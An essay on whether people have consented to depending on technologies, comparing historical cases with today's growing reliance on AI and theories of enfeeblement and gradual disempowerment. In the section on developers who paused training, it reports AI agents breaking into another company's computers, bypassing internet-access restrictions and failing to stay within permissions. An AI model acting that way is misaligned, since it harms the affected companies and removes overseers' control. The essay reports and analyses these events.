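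Portuguese traders brought guns to Japan in 1543, and Japanese smiths soon learned to make them. In *Giving Up the Gun* (1979), Noel Perrin, who taught English at Dartmouth, argued that Japan had more guns than any other country by the end of the century and then gave them up. The Tokugawa family, who won control of the country after 1600, confined gunmaking to a few places and required a licence for each order. Production fell, and the samurai returned to swords. Perrin, who had nuclear weapons in mind, concluded that people can choose to give up an advanced technology.

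Historians of Japan have objected to much of this. David Howell, in *The Social Life of Firearms in Tokugawa Japan* (2009), shows that farmers kept large numbers of guns to protect their crops from boar and deer. Officials registered and licensed these guns, and in some areas villagers owned more guns than the warriors did. Lords also kept guns in their castles, and some samurai continued to study gunnery.

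Perrin was right that guns became much less important in Japanese warfare, but wars also became much rarer. After the government crushed a rebellion in 1638, Japan had no major conflict for more than two centuries. A government that has beaten its rivals has little reason to buy better guns and a strong reason to stop anyone else from buying them. Control by the victors explains more of the evidence than a change in national attitudes toward guns.

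Perrin himself described a slow series of restrictions, with no moment when Japan abolished guns. Rulers imposed these restrictions without a vote by farmers or gunsmiths, and they could also reverse them. Two centuries of peace and a wide sea had made it safe for Japan to fall behind militarily. That changed when American warships arrived in 1853, and Japan began to rearm with modern weapons.

### Sweden's nuclear referendum

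In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. A year later, Swedes voted on the future of nuclear power in their country, where six reactors were running and six more were finished or under construction. The ballot offered three proposals, called lines.

| Option | Main supporters | Proposal | Share of votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line 1 | Moderates (conservatives) | Use up to 12 reactors, then phase out nuclear power as jobs and welfare allow | 18.9% |
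| Line 2 | Social Democrats and Liberals | The same, with more energy saving and public ownership of large power plants | 39.1% |
| Line 3 | Centre Party and Communists | Stop expansion and close the six working reactors within ten years | 38.7% |

The other 3.3 per cent cast blank votes, and about 76 per cent of voters took part.

All three lines included an end to nuclear power, so a voter who wanted to keep it indefinitely had no option to choose. The result is also hard to interpret. Line 2 narrowly beat Line 3, but 58 per cent voted for one of the two lines that would first double the number of working reactors. Whoever writes the options has a good deal of power over the result, and the same would be true of a public vote on AI.

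Sweden's referendum on nuclear power was only advisory. Parliament decided to close all the reactors by 2010, a date that had not been on the ballot. Although the country had voted to leave nuclear power, it became much more dependent on it as the remaining reactors started up. By the late 1980s, nuclear power supplied nearly half of Sweden's electricity.

Politicians revised the policy several times. After the Chernobyl accident in 1986 they planned to close the first reactors in the mid-1990s, but they dropped that plan in 1991 and the 2010 deadline in 1997. The two reactors at Barsebäck, across the water from Copenhagen, closed in 1999 and 2005. In 2010 parliament voted 174 to 172 to let companies replace old reactors. Between 2015 and 2020 the owners closed four more, largely because the reactors were losing money. In 2023 parliament removed the limit on the number of reactors.

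People who were children in 1980, or not yet born, had as good a claim to decide in 2010 as their parents had thirty years earlier, so it would be too simple to say that politicians betrayed the voters. But parliament never asked the public again, so the later decisions had less direct popular backing than the one they replaced. And no later vote can remove the need to keep the reactors' spent fuel isolated for about 100,000 years.

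### Comparing the four decisions

| Case | Who had a say | What they knew | Could they revise it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amish telephones | Baptised men and women, guided by their leaders | What telephones had done in their own homes | Yes, at reviews twice a year |
| Cherokee printing | A council of men | That many Cherokees already read the script | Yes, though removal soon disrupted everything |
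| Japanese guns | The shogun, other lords and their officials | What guns had done in decades of war | Yes, and they did so in the 1850s |
| Swedish reactors | Adult voters, then parliament | Eight years of commercial nuclear power and one serious accident abroad | Yes, but at a growing cost |

Consent was greatest among the Amish, who decided in a group small enough to meet in a barn, and least in Japan, even though Japan is the case people most often cite as a civilization changing its mind about a technology.

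In each case, people decided after they had seen the technology in use. David Collingridge explained in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) why the timing is difficult. While a technology is new, people can easily change course but do not know what it will do. By the time they know, so much depends on it that change is slow and expensive. The Amish got the timing right with the telephone, partly because a quarrel made them decide early. Sweden voted when it could still have managed with six reactors or none, and then built so many that it no longer could.

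### Why such decisions are rare

A group can decide together only if its members know who belongs to it. An Amish district has a list of baptised adults, and those who cannot accept a decision may move. The population profile lists church conflicts among the reasons Amish families start new settlements. Foragers in the Levant lived in many separate bands, and no band could decide for the others.

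The group also needs a decision procedure that its members recognise. Without one, the Amish families who disliked the telephone could only have disconnected their own phones, and their neighbours would have gone on gossiping by phone. The procedure can be simple, but members have to accept its result even when they lose.

People must also be able to see when they have something to decide. A telephone wire or a nuclear power station is easier to notice than a slightly larger barley field, and by the time farming has become a way of life, there may be no single step left to vote on. The Amish create regular occasions to decide by reviewing their rules twice a year, whether or not anything has gone wrong.

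Finally, a group that refuses a useful technology needs protection from those who accept it. Foragers often lost their land to farmers, but an Amish farmer who works with horses can keep his farm because American courts and police protect his property from neighbours with tractors. The sea gave Japan similar protection until 1853. A group can adopt a technology without such protection. The Cherokees had none, but the technology they were adopting made them better able to deal with their rivals.

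Even the Amish are only partly protected, because they have to earn a living among people with fewer rules. Ben, who owns a deli in Lancaster County, told Michigan Public (2013) that he would love to have accounting software, but he still kept his books with pencil and paper and meant to think hard before buying a computer. Nolt reports that more Amish business owners came to see phones as essential to their work, especially after the 2009 recession, when competition for customers increased. Their churches could still refuse to allow phones, but some members would then lose business or have to find other work.

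## How reliance on AI is forming and who decides it

Most people who use AI tried a chatbot, found it useful and kept using it. Few first took part in the kind of discussion that an Amish district holds about a telephone. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. IT之家's *OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026), an article on a Chinese technology site, lists 100 million weekly users in November 2023 and 400 million in February 2025. The number passed a billion in August 2026 and reached 1.2 billion, about one person in seven worldwide, by late September, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's*. In December OpenAI told journalists that more than 100 million people were paying, as Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026) reports. All these counts come from OpenAI.

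Businesses have been slower to adopt AI. The share of American businesses using it rose from 17.3 per cent in November 2025 to 24.6 per cent in early October 2026, according to US Census Bureau figures on the consultancy Kent Applied's page *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. Among firms with 250 or more staff, the average over the latest six surveys was 40.7 per cent, according to Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*. Figures from before November 2025 are much lower, partly because the bureau then asked only whether firms used AI to produce goods or services. It now asks about any business function.

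### Using AI and needing it

None of these numbers measures whether people could stop using AI. A firm that uses it every day may still be able to work without it, like a commuter who drives to work but could take the bus.

*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. It found that 69 per cent of firms used AI, a much higher share than the Census Bureau found, presumably because the two surveys covered different firms and used different questions. But the executives used AI for an average of only 1.5 hours a week, and nine in ten said it had not affected employment or productivity at their firm over the previous three years.

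The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) reports a similar pattern. In an August 2026 survey of 2,473 owners, 86 per cent used AI, but only 15 per cent had fully built it into their core operations. All had been through a Goldman Sachs training programme, so they are probably keener on new tools than most owners. Of those using AI, 84 per cent said it had not changed the size of their workforce, so the people who used to do the work are probably still at most of these firms and could take it back.

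A survey by the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, came closer to measuring dependence. Texas Border Business' *How Digital Innovation Is Reshaping U.S. Small Businesses* (2026) reports that 78 per cent of small businesses using AI said that limiting their access would slow their growth. The same report warns about the cost of state AI laws, so the Chamber had a reason to want a high number. A firm that would grow more slowly without AI could also still operate without it.

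The way people use AI is changing. In September 2026 OpenAI introduced agents called dots, which run all the time. According to Mediasat, a dot monitors the user's email and calendar, points out changes she may have missed, and can sign in to websites with her permission, though she has to confirm every payment. Such an agent keeps working until somebody decides to stop it, so the user doesn't decide each time to use it, as she does when she asks a chatbot a question.

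### Three studies of lost skill

People who keep their jobs could still become dependent on AI if they forget how to work without it. The most worrying evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor looks through a camera for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers four Polish centres that had begun to use AI to mark suspicious spots on the screen. It compares examinations that doctors did without AI in the three months before the centres introduced it with those they did without AI in the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 patients before, and in 22.4 per cent of 648 patients after. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

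Perhaps the doctors had got used to waiting for the AI to mark something. But other things may have changed between the two periods. The centres did 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, including those with AI, so the doctors may have been more tired or seen different patients. Even with AI, they found adenomas in only 25.3 per cent of patients, a lower rate than they had achieved without it in the first period. If forgetting how to look were the whole explanation, the AI would probably have made up for more of the loss.

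Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, avoided this problem by assigning people at random. They asked 52 programmers, most early in their careers, to learn an unfamiliar set of programming tools, and gave half an AI assistant. Everyone then took a quiz without help. The programmers who used AI scored 50 per cent on average and the others 67 per cent, with the largest gap on questions about finding errors in code. Those with AI finished only about two minutes sooner, a difference that could easily be due to chance. People who asked the assistant to explain things did better than those who had it write the code, though they may have been more curious to begin with. The quiz came straight after a single session, so the trial did not measure what happens over months of work. Shen and Tamkin did the research at Anthropic, which sells a coding assistant, so they had no commercial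 reason to find this result.

The programmers had failed to acquire a skill rather than lost one. A software firm could lose a skill in this way without any of its staff losing it, as happened with the South Slavic singers. Its senior programmers could still check what the AI wrote, so nobody would notice a problem until those programmers retired.

*Your Brain on ChatGPT* (Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues, 2025) is the best known of the three studies and the hardest to interpret. In it, 54 adults wrote short essays over three sessions while sensors recorded their brains' electrical activity. One group used ChatGPT, one used a search engine and one used neither. After the first session, 15 of the 18 ChatGPT users could not correctly quote a sentence from their own essay, compared with 2 of 18 in each of the other groups. The ChatGPT users also had the weakest links between activity in different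 parts of the brain.

Eighteen people came back for a fourth session and swapped methods. Those who switched from ChatGPT to writing unaided showed weaker links between brain regions than people who had written unaided from the start. The difference may reflect practice rather than lasting damage, because the second group had already written unaided three times, while the first group was doing it for the first time in the study. It is also unsurprising that people cannot quote sentences they did not compose.

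### How reliance could become lock-in

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) describes how people who hand over tasks to AI could lose both the ability to do them and the motive to learn, and therefore have to hand over more. The paper calls the result enfeeblement. Competition could drive the process, because a firm that waits for its staff to understand every decision will be slower than one that doesn't.

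In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) focus more on institutions. They argue that economies and governments serve people tolerably well partly because people steer them on purpose, for example by voting, going on strike or choosing what to buy, and partly because these institutions need people. Firms need workers and customers who have earned enough to buy things, and governments need taxpayers. Kulveit and colleagues think we underestimate how much depends on this need because institutions have always needed us.

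Suppose AI becomes better and cheaper than people at nearly all mental work. A firm that replaces its staff undercuts one that keeps them. Students see this coming and stop training for the work, so even a firm that wants to hire people can no longer find them. Wages become a smaller part of the economy, and governments come to depend on taxes on AI profits, which gives them less reason to care what citizens want. Citizens might try to use the government to protect their jobs, but by then the companies that profit from AI have more money to influence both the government and public opinion.

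People might not get poorer at first. Suppose an economy has an income of 100, of which workers get 60. AI makes the economy ten times as large, while the workers' share falls from 60 per cent to 10 per cent. Workers now get 100, so if prices stay the same they can buy two-thirds more than before. But because their share of all income is smaller, producers have less reason to make what workers want. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. In the worse case, which they call absolute disempowerment, AI systems outbid people for land and energy until many people cannot afford necessities.

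The argument depends on its first step, that AI will replace people in nearly everything. This has not happened so far, and Kulveit and colleagues note that workers' share of American income has stayed at around 60 per cent for more than a century. They may also overestimate how well being needed protects people. The rulers of Uruk needed weavers, and got them by taking captives. Kulveit and colleagues accept that institutions have done terrible things to people they needed, but claim that there was a limit, because a state that starved its workers would eventually collapse. They argue that this limit would disappear if states no longer needed workers.

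In both of these accounts, the danger is that AI or the institutions that use it stop working in people's interests. Krook (2025), in *When Autonomy Breaks*, thinks people would lose something even if AI always acted for their good. He imagines artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do most of what people can, giving better advice than anyone could work out alone on what to eat, whom to date and how to vote. People follow this advice because they would do worse on their own. Eventually they can no longer choose for themselves, and humanity is like an adult under a conservatorship, with a court-appointed guardian running their life.

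Krook argues that contentment would not make up for this, citing the defenders of American slavery, who claimed that enslaved people were happy. Frederick Douglass, who had escaped from slavery, replied that slaves sang most when they were most unhappy. The example is a good warning against inferring consent from how people look, but it is a poor analogy for AI because slaveholders used force, whereas someone with a clever adviser can ignore the advice.

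Two of Krook's assumptions are also in tension. He holds that no reward can compensate for the loss of autonomy, and that it will become illogical for people to make their own decisions when doing so gives worse results. If autonomy is worth that much, it would be logical to choose your own job even if you ended up with a somewhat worse one. His argument is stronger if people hand over small decisions one at a time. Hardly anyone gives up their autonomy by letting an app choose dinner, and they may never face a choice about handing over all their decisions together.

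All these routes involve delegation, but people can delegate a great deal and still be able to reverse it. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, point out that people may keep the right to decide, something to replace the system with, and institutions that can change the arrangement. People would be permanently disempowered only if they lost every realistic way of restoring their influence. A hospital that reads its scans with AI but still employs radiologists can switch the AI off. If the hospital closed its radiology department twenty years ago and no medical school teaches the subject, it still has the legal right to switch the AI off but can't use that right in practice, because nobody could read the scans.

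### Kaczynski, Joy and the idea of drift

The worry that people might slide into depending on machines is much older than chatbots. Butler had it in the nineteenth century, and Winner's *Autonomous Technology* (1977) has a section on "technological drift". The passage that made the idea famous among technologists is by Theodore Kaczynski, a former mathematician who killed three people and injured many others with bombs over 17 years. It comes from his long attack on industrial society, which The Washington Post (1995) printed in September of that year.

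Kaczynski supposes that computer scientists have built machines that do everything better than people. He expects people to let the machines make more and more decisions because the results are better, without humanity handing over power or the machines seizing it. Eventually society becomes too complex for people to run themselves, and they cannot turn the machines off because doing so "would amount to suicide".

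Two of his other arguments explain why nobody would stop this. The first is that an optional technology may not stay optional. At first nobody needed a car, but once most people had one, planners and builders spread cities out until many residents could not walk to work or the shops. The second is that people who would resist losing control of their lives all at once will accept losing it in small steps, since each step seems to do some good.

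The inventor Ray Kurzweil quoted Kaczynski's passage about machines in *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, where readers had to turn the page to find out who wrote it. One of those readers, Bill Joy, chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, reprinted the passage in his *Wired* article *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000). Joy called Kaczynski's actions murderous, and one of the bombs had gravely injured a friend of his, but he admitted that he "saw some merit in the reasoning". The Register complained in *Sun scientist Joy on the future that doesn't need us* (2000) that others had focused on this one quotation, although Joy was mainly worried about technologies that could copy themselves.

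Joy took his worries to Danny Hillis, a designer of supercomputers. Hillis replied that the changes would come gradually and that we would get used to them. He was talking about people merging with robots, but many would say the same about dependence on AI. That prediction is probably right, but it is not very reassuring, because people can also get used to bad arrangements.

Kaczynski was right that a series of sensible choices can leave people without a way back, as the population ratchet shows, but wrong that nobody can resist. He thought it would have been absurd to refuse the telephone, which he said had "no disadvantages", yet the Old Order Amish had given up their home telephones decades earlier. The drift argument also does not support his conclusion that revolutionaries should bring down the industrial system. He objected to a dependence that nobody had agreed to, but billions of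 people would have refused his way of ending it. He conceded that many people would die, because the world could no longer feed itself without advanced technology.

### Would people go along with it?

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026), a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, thinks scenarios of gradual disempowerment by AI leave out most of what people do when a technology threatens them. One of his two main targets is Kulveit and colleagues, who in his view describe feedback that makes disempowerment worse and ignore feedback that would slow it, such as strikes, riots, new laws and changes in what people think AI is for. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers broke threshing machines in the 1830s. People have begun to resist AI through hunger strikes, attempts to corrupt training data and, in Hollywood, a writers' strike.

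He also doubts that AI will spread in the same way everywhere. The European Union regulates it more strictly than the United States, and China's government controls both the technology and what people say about it. He cites Alex Roland, a historian of military technology, who said that an invention opens a door but people decide whether to walk through it.

All of this makes a smooth worldwide slide less likely. But Jedlička admits that the machine-breakers had little lasting effect, so even if people do resist, they may not succeed. He is also slightly unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who do ask whether people would notice and coordinate. They answer that people might try and fail, because whoever loses economic influence also loses political influence. Part of Jedlička's own account supports them. He expects AI to create a large group of workers and firms whose livelihoods depend on its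 growth and who would defend it against everyone else, which would make lock-in more likely.

Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) have a different reason for doubt in *AI as Normal Technology*. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet. A laboratory can invent a method in months, but companies then have to build reliable products, customers have to learn to use them, and organisations have to rearrange their work. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electric motors because they first had to change their layout. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread at a similar pace, and think more and more human work will consist of telling AI systems what to do and checking the results.

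The business surveys fit this view quite well. The executives who told Yotzov and colleagues that AI had changed little expected it to raise productivity by only 1.4 per cent and cut employment by 0.7 per cent over the next three years. The claim that people will stay in control looks weaker after the summer of 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's computers. Even if Narayanan and Kapoor are right about the pace, that would only give people time. People can still become dependent on a normal technology such as electricity, and Spain came to a halt when its power failed.

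### Users and employers

A man who asks a chatbot about a rash can ask a pharmacist next time. Most individual users could still easily stop using AI, so their use is some evidence of what they want. It is much weaker evidence of whether they would like to live in a society where people had forgotten how to manage without AI, because nobody has asked them about that.

Employees have less freedom, and often nobody at the firm has thought about its use of AI as a whole. Of the small-business owners in the Goldman Sachs survey who used AI, about 74 per cent had no formal policy on how their staff should use it, The Tribune reports. One employee might use it to draft quotes and another to check the accounts. After a year, the firm may rely on AI without anyone having decided that it should.

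In larger organisations a default setting can have the same effect. OpenAI switches its dots on by default in Enterprise workspaces, according to Mediasat. The silence of a manager who never looks at the setting counts as consent by Simmons's standards only if he knew he had something to decide, and his staff have even less say.

Workers with a strong union can have more say over whether they use AI. In 2023 American film and television writers went on strike for 148 days, partly over AI. Under the contract that ended the strike, a studio cannot require a writer to use AI. The writers knew what the technology could do, bargained over it together and could renegotiate the terms three years later. But most people who work with AI have no such union, and the contract cannot stop audiences from watching films that others make without writers.

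### Developers who stopped

A handful of companies decide which AI systems exist. In 2026 some of them showed that they could pause training. OpenAI discovered in July that its agents had probably attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It then paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had paused some of its riskier training for several weeks.

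In September another OpenAI agent bypassed restrictions on its internet access, and the company announced a wider pause on training and testing its most capable models with tools. Reuters then reported, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), that OpenAI had dropped plans to release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra in October. In tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its permissions.

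These decisions show that the next model is not inevitable. They were about security, and no company said it was stopping because people might come to rely on its products too much. That is unsurprising, since a company that sells subscriptions wants its customers to keep coming back. The inventors themselves judged when to stop and when to start again, and Thamus might have objected to that.

### Attempts to decide together

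Some people have tried to give scientists and the public a say in the decision. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published a *Statement on Superintelligence*. It called for a ban on developing AI that outperforms people at essentially all mental tasks until there is "strong public buy-in" and scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited researchers in the field, along with politicians, clergy and actors.

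Few proposals about AI have made the public's agreement a condition in this way. But the statement does not explain how to tell whether that condition has been met. A poll, a referendum and a vote in a legislature could all give different answers, and Sweden's nuclear referendum shows how much the result depends on who writes the options. It would also have to be clear which public had to agree, because a ban in one country would not bind laboratories in another. The statement also concerns systems that do not yet exist, so someone could sign it and still use a chatbot to write emails, and the world could become dependent on AI without anyone building a superintelligence.

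An open letter titled *Pacing the Frontier* appeared in July 2026, and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, used the phrase in a September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the companies coordinate how fast they advance, and that governments cooperate. Anthropic committed only to the first proposal, which it could carry out alone. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to match that commitment, while Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down. As Assadi's and Alexander's arguments would suggest, even a company that wants to go slower has to persuade its rivals.

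On 29 September President Trump and six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed an accord at the White House. The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee safety (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. Because an elected president signed it, the public has an indirect and weak link to the decision. But nobody voted on the terms, and they cover how companies should build AI but not how much of its work society should hand over.

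Legislatures come closest to the procedure that an Amish district has. The European Union's AI Act, which its parliament passed in 2024, bans some uses of AI and regulates others, such as choosing between job applicants. Legislators can revise it as they learn more, and they have already postponed some of its main duties. Like the other attempts, the Act deals with particular systems and harms. It is harder to write a law about people gradually losing the ability to do without a safe product than to ban a dangerous one.

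### How far people have chosen this

The people making decisions about AI are easier to name than their counterparts in any Neolithic village. Users and employers decide what to delegate, a few executives decide what to build and when to pause, and governments decide some of the limits. So far none of them has decided whether humanity should depend on AI. If humanity does come to depend on it, this will mostly have happened gradually, without such a decision, though unlike early farming it will have had help from companies that stood to gain.

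People know a fair amount about relying on AI. Anyone with a phone can read Kaczynski's argument, the replies to it and the study of the Polish doctors. But experts disagree about whether AI will transform society in a few years or over several decades, and a person who can't tell who is right doesn't know very well what she is agreeing to. Even the people who run the AI companies were surprised by what their agents did in July.

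Refusing to use AI is still easy for a retired person, but it is harder for an employee whose employer expects twice as many reports a week. Refusing could become even harder without anyone threatening the employee, as it did for farmers who didn't buy fertiliser.

Most firms could probably still go back to working without AI. Adoption figures will not show when this changes, because every firm could use AI and still be able to stop. Better measures would be how many hospitals could read a week's scans without AI, or how many software firms still train beginners to find their own mistakes.

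Neither those beginners nor the patients chose the arrangement. A girl who is ten in 2026 has probably had no say in whether her school lets pupils write with AI. By the time she can vote, she will already have either learned or failed to learn to write an essay by herself.

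## What the precedents can and cannot justify

People cite the older dependences both to calm worries about AI and to strengthen them. The table puts the five questions to each case.

| Case | Who decided? | What did they know? | Could they refuse? | Could they go back? | Whom else did it bind? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farming | Households and small groups | How plants grow, but not how farmers would live | Yes, until farmers began to take foragers' land | Yes, until there were too many people to live on wild food | Displaced foragers and nearly everyone born since |
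| States | Rulers, chiefs and priests | Little at first; later, outsiders could watch a state at work | Captives could not; many farmers could move away | Yes, until states covered most of the land | Captives, children and conquered neighbours |
| Writing | Clerks and rulers, later parents and parliaments | A good deal, including Plato's objections | They could refuse to learn, but not to live under written records | A society could, until its food and money depended on records | Schoolchildren, and people who could not read the records |
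| Supply chains | Inventors, governments, firms, farmers and shoppers | What each product did, but seldom what relying on it would mean | Usually, at a rising cost | Not since populations outgrew the old harvests | Nearly half of humanity, whom synthetic fertiliser feeds |
| AI | Users, employers, a few companies and some governments | The main arguments, but not which experts are right | Most private users can; many employees cannot | Mostly yes, in 2026 | Pupils, patients and later generations |

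AI is the only case in the table where most people could still go back, so arguments about it, unlike those about farming, can still change what people do as well as what they think.

### The reassuring argument

Someone who worries that nobody has agreed to depend on AI will soon hear that nobody agreed to depend on farming either. Set out in steps, the reply goes:

1. Nobody consented to humanity's dependence on farming, states, writing or industry.
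2. Those dependences turned out well.
3. So a dependence can turn out well even if nobody consented to it.
4. So the lack of consent is no objection to depending on AI.

The first three steps are reasonable. Anyone who thinks a dependence is a catastrophe just because nobody agreed to it has to think the same of agriculture. But the conclusion about AI doesn't follow, because a good result does not remove every objection to how it came about. In *Energy Policy and the Further Future*, the philosopher Derek Parfit imagines driving drunk and causing a crash in which a man loses a leg. A year later war breaks out, and the injury keeps the man out of the army, where he would have died. The crash saved his life, but Parfit is still to blame, because he could have predicted only that he might hurt someone.

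A more modest version of the argument is that dependence on AI will probably turn out well because earlier dependences did. How far the record supports this is uncertain, partly because only civilizations that survived can examine it. Suppose each of four dependences had an even chance of wiping out the civilization that took it up. Only one civilization in sixteen would survive all four. If the chance had been one in a hundred each time, about 96 per cent would survive. In both cases, the survivors' historians would look back on four successes. Philosophers disagree about whether those historians could treat their own survival as a sign that the risks had been low. This hardly matters for farming, because we have other reasons to doubt that it could have killed everyone, but those reasons do not apply to AI.

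Even when a new dependence doesn't destroy a civilization, some people are missing from the record. In his blog post *Agriculture was a mistake…except to the 7 billion people*, the biologist PZ Myers objects to Diamond's picture of leisured foragers. Adult foragers can talk cheerfully about mongongo nuts, he writes, but many children died before adulthood, and "the dead don't speak". He is right, and we also lack the accounts of the bands whom farmers drove off their land and the captive women in Uruk's weaving sheds. Nearly everyone who now says that farming and states turned out well descends from people who survived the change.

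How we judge the move to farming also depends on when we judge it. *From the Paleolithic to the Present*, a history of happiness, claims that foragers who survived early childhood often lived past sixty, which compares well with most societies before the industrial revolution. That may be too optimistic, but Myers does not think farming by itself made life safe either. He points out that Charles Darwin, a rich man, lost three of his ten children, and credits the improvement since then to farming together with hygiene and medicine. Farming is about 11,500 years old, and most people went without modern medicine for more than 11,000 of those years. By demographers' rough estimates, most of the people born since farming began were born before 1800. One reader commented under the post that "we can't pretend that all the suffering for thousands of years didn't happen".

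A Sumerian making the reassuring argument in 2500 BC would therefore have struggled to defend its second step. If dependence on AI followed the same timetable, most people would not start to benefit until about the year 13,000.

### Plato's failed forecast

Another reassuring argument relies on writing alone:

1. Plato's Thamus warned that writing would weaken memory and make readers seem wiser than they were.
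2. Writing has done far more good than harm.
3. Critics of AI now give much the same warning.
4. So they are probably wrong too.

Even if we ignore the South Slavic singers and count Thamus as mistaken, he is one critic of one tool. People retell his mistake because it makes a good story. They seldom mention the public health experts of the 1920s, such as Alice Hamilton, who correctly warned that lead in petrol would poison people.

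Showing that critics are usually wrong would not help much in judging whether the next tool is safe. Suppose critics complain about every important new tool, and one tool in five does serious harm. Four in five of their complaints are then mistaken, but the chance that the next tool does serious harm is still one in five, just as it would be if they had said nothing. Their complaint about it is not evidence of harm or safety, because they would have complained either way.

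To draw lessons about AI from the history of writing, we would need to know why writing did so little damage and whether the same reason applies to AI. A likely explanation is that a text only stores words. Readers still have to find the right passage, work out what it means and decide what to do about it, so they keep practising those skills. A chatbot can do all three for them. But it can also answer questions, which Socrates complained that a text cannot do. Because the two tools differ so much, even a small trial of programmers learning with AI is better evidence about AI than how Plato's forecast about writing turned out.

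### The warning argument

Tony Lowes, an Irish environmental campaigner, draws the opposite lesson from farming in the Irish Examiner's *Could AI be as transformative as the emergence of agriculture?* Our ancestors, he writes, "did not vote for inequality, disease, and landlords" when they began planting fields. The argument behind warnings like his usually runs:

1. Foragers slid into farming and eventually could not get out.
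2. Farming was bad for humanity overall.
3. People are sliding into dependence on AI in much the same way.
4. So we should stop before we can't get out of that either.

The argument depends on the claim that farming was bad, because being unable to reverse a change is not bad in itself. Nobody minds, for example, that smallpox can't easily come back. Yet Lowes himself says that very few people would seriously want a world without agriculture, towns, hospitals or schools.

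Diamond does think farming was bad overall. Equitable Growth's *Agriculture the Worst Mistake in the History of the Human Race?*, a post from an American economic think tank, accepts most of his facts but not his verdict. It calls farming a bonanza for the generations that discovered it, partly because it gave more food for an hour's work. Bowles and Choi's figures cast doubt on the claim about food per hour, but the rest of the explanation doesn't depend on it. Before modern technology and birth control, populations grew until each mother had, on average, one daughter who lived to have children. For numbers to stay level, if foragers had two daughters each, one would have to die young or stay childless. If farmers, who could have children more often, had four, three would. Farmers also had fewer accidents while hunting and travelling, so more of those deaths had to come from hunger and disease.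 In the long run, people could be worse off because farming had made it easier to raise children.

Whether that was a disaster depends on how we compare a few people who live well with many who live badly. Suppose, with invented numbers, that five million foragers have a well-being of 10 each and 500 million farmers have 2 each. The farmers have twenty times as much well-being in total (1,000 million against 50 million), but a fifth as much on average. In a late paper, *Future People, the Non-Identity Problem, and Person-Affecting Principles*, Parfit asks whether it would be better in itself for more people to exist if their lives were worth living. He reports that some people say yes, some say no and others have no view. Equitable Growth criticizes Diamond for treating this open question as closed. It adds that only dense populations could produce enough thinkers for humanity to escape poverty.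 That is probably the best defence of the hungry centuries, though the benefit came too late for the people who lived through them.

A weaker warning doesn't require a verdict on farming. Suppose that relying on AI has an 80 per cent chance of making life better by 10 units and a 20 per cent chance of making it worse by 50. If people can't go back, the expected result is a loss of 2 (0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 50). If they can go back when things go badly, and doing so leaves them 5 units worse off, the expected result is a gain of 7 (0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 5). In this example, the technology is worth adopting only if people can go back. These numbers are invented too, and if the chance of failure were below one in six, relying on AI would be worthwhile even with no way back. But the history of farming has to show only that people can lose the ability to go back without noticing, and the evidence for that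 is good.

Lowes is mostly concerned with who gains. A friend in his late fifties writes code for a small Irish financial firm, which has told him that AI may take over his job unless the firm grows quickly. Lowes wants people to bargain early over shorter hours, retraining and local services, which is sensible whether or not farming was a mistake.

### Approval after the fact

Myers ends his post by pointing out that he and his children are alive, and asks what blessings he is missing because his ancestors took up farming. Most people would answer as he expects, but living after the change may have shaped what they want, so their approval may not settle whether the change was good.

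In the fable, a fox who cannot reach some grapes decides that they are sour. In *Sour grapes*, a chapter first published in 1982, the social theorist Jon Elster uses the term "adaptive preferences" for wants that people adjust to what they can get. The fox doesn't want the grapes, but only because he can't have them, and if satisfying wants is all that matters, nobody wrongs him by keeping him away from them.

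A preface to a later edition of Elster's book *Sour Grapes* considers the extreme case, in which people's wants adapt completely. They would then be satisfied whatever anyone did, so we could not use their satisfaction to decide what to do. The same problem arises if we hope that future people will vindicate our dependence on AI. Assadi expects them to find their situation reasonable whatever happens. If so, they would also have approved of a world that used AI sparingly, and their approval, even if sincere, would not show that dependence was the better choice.

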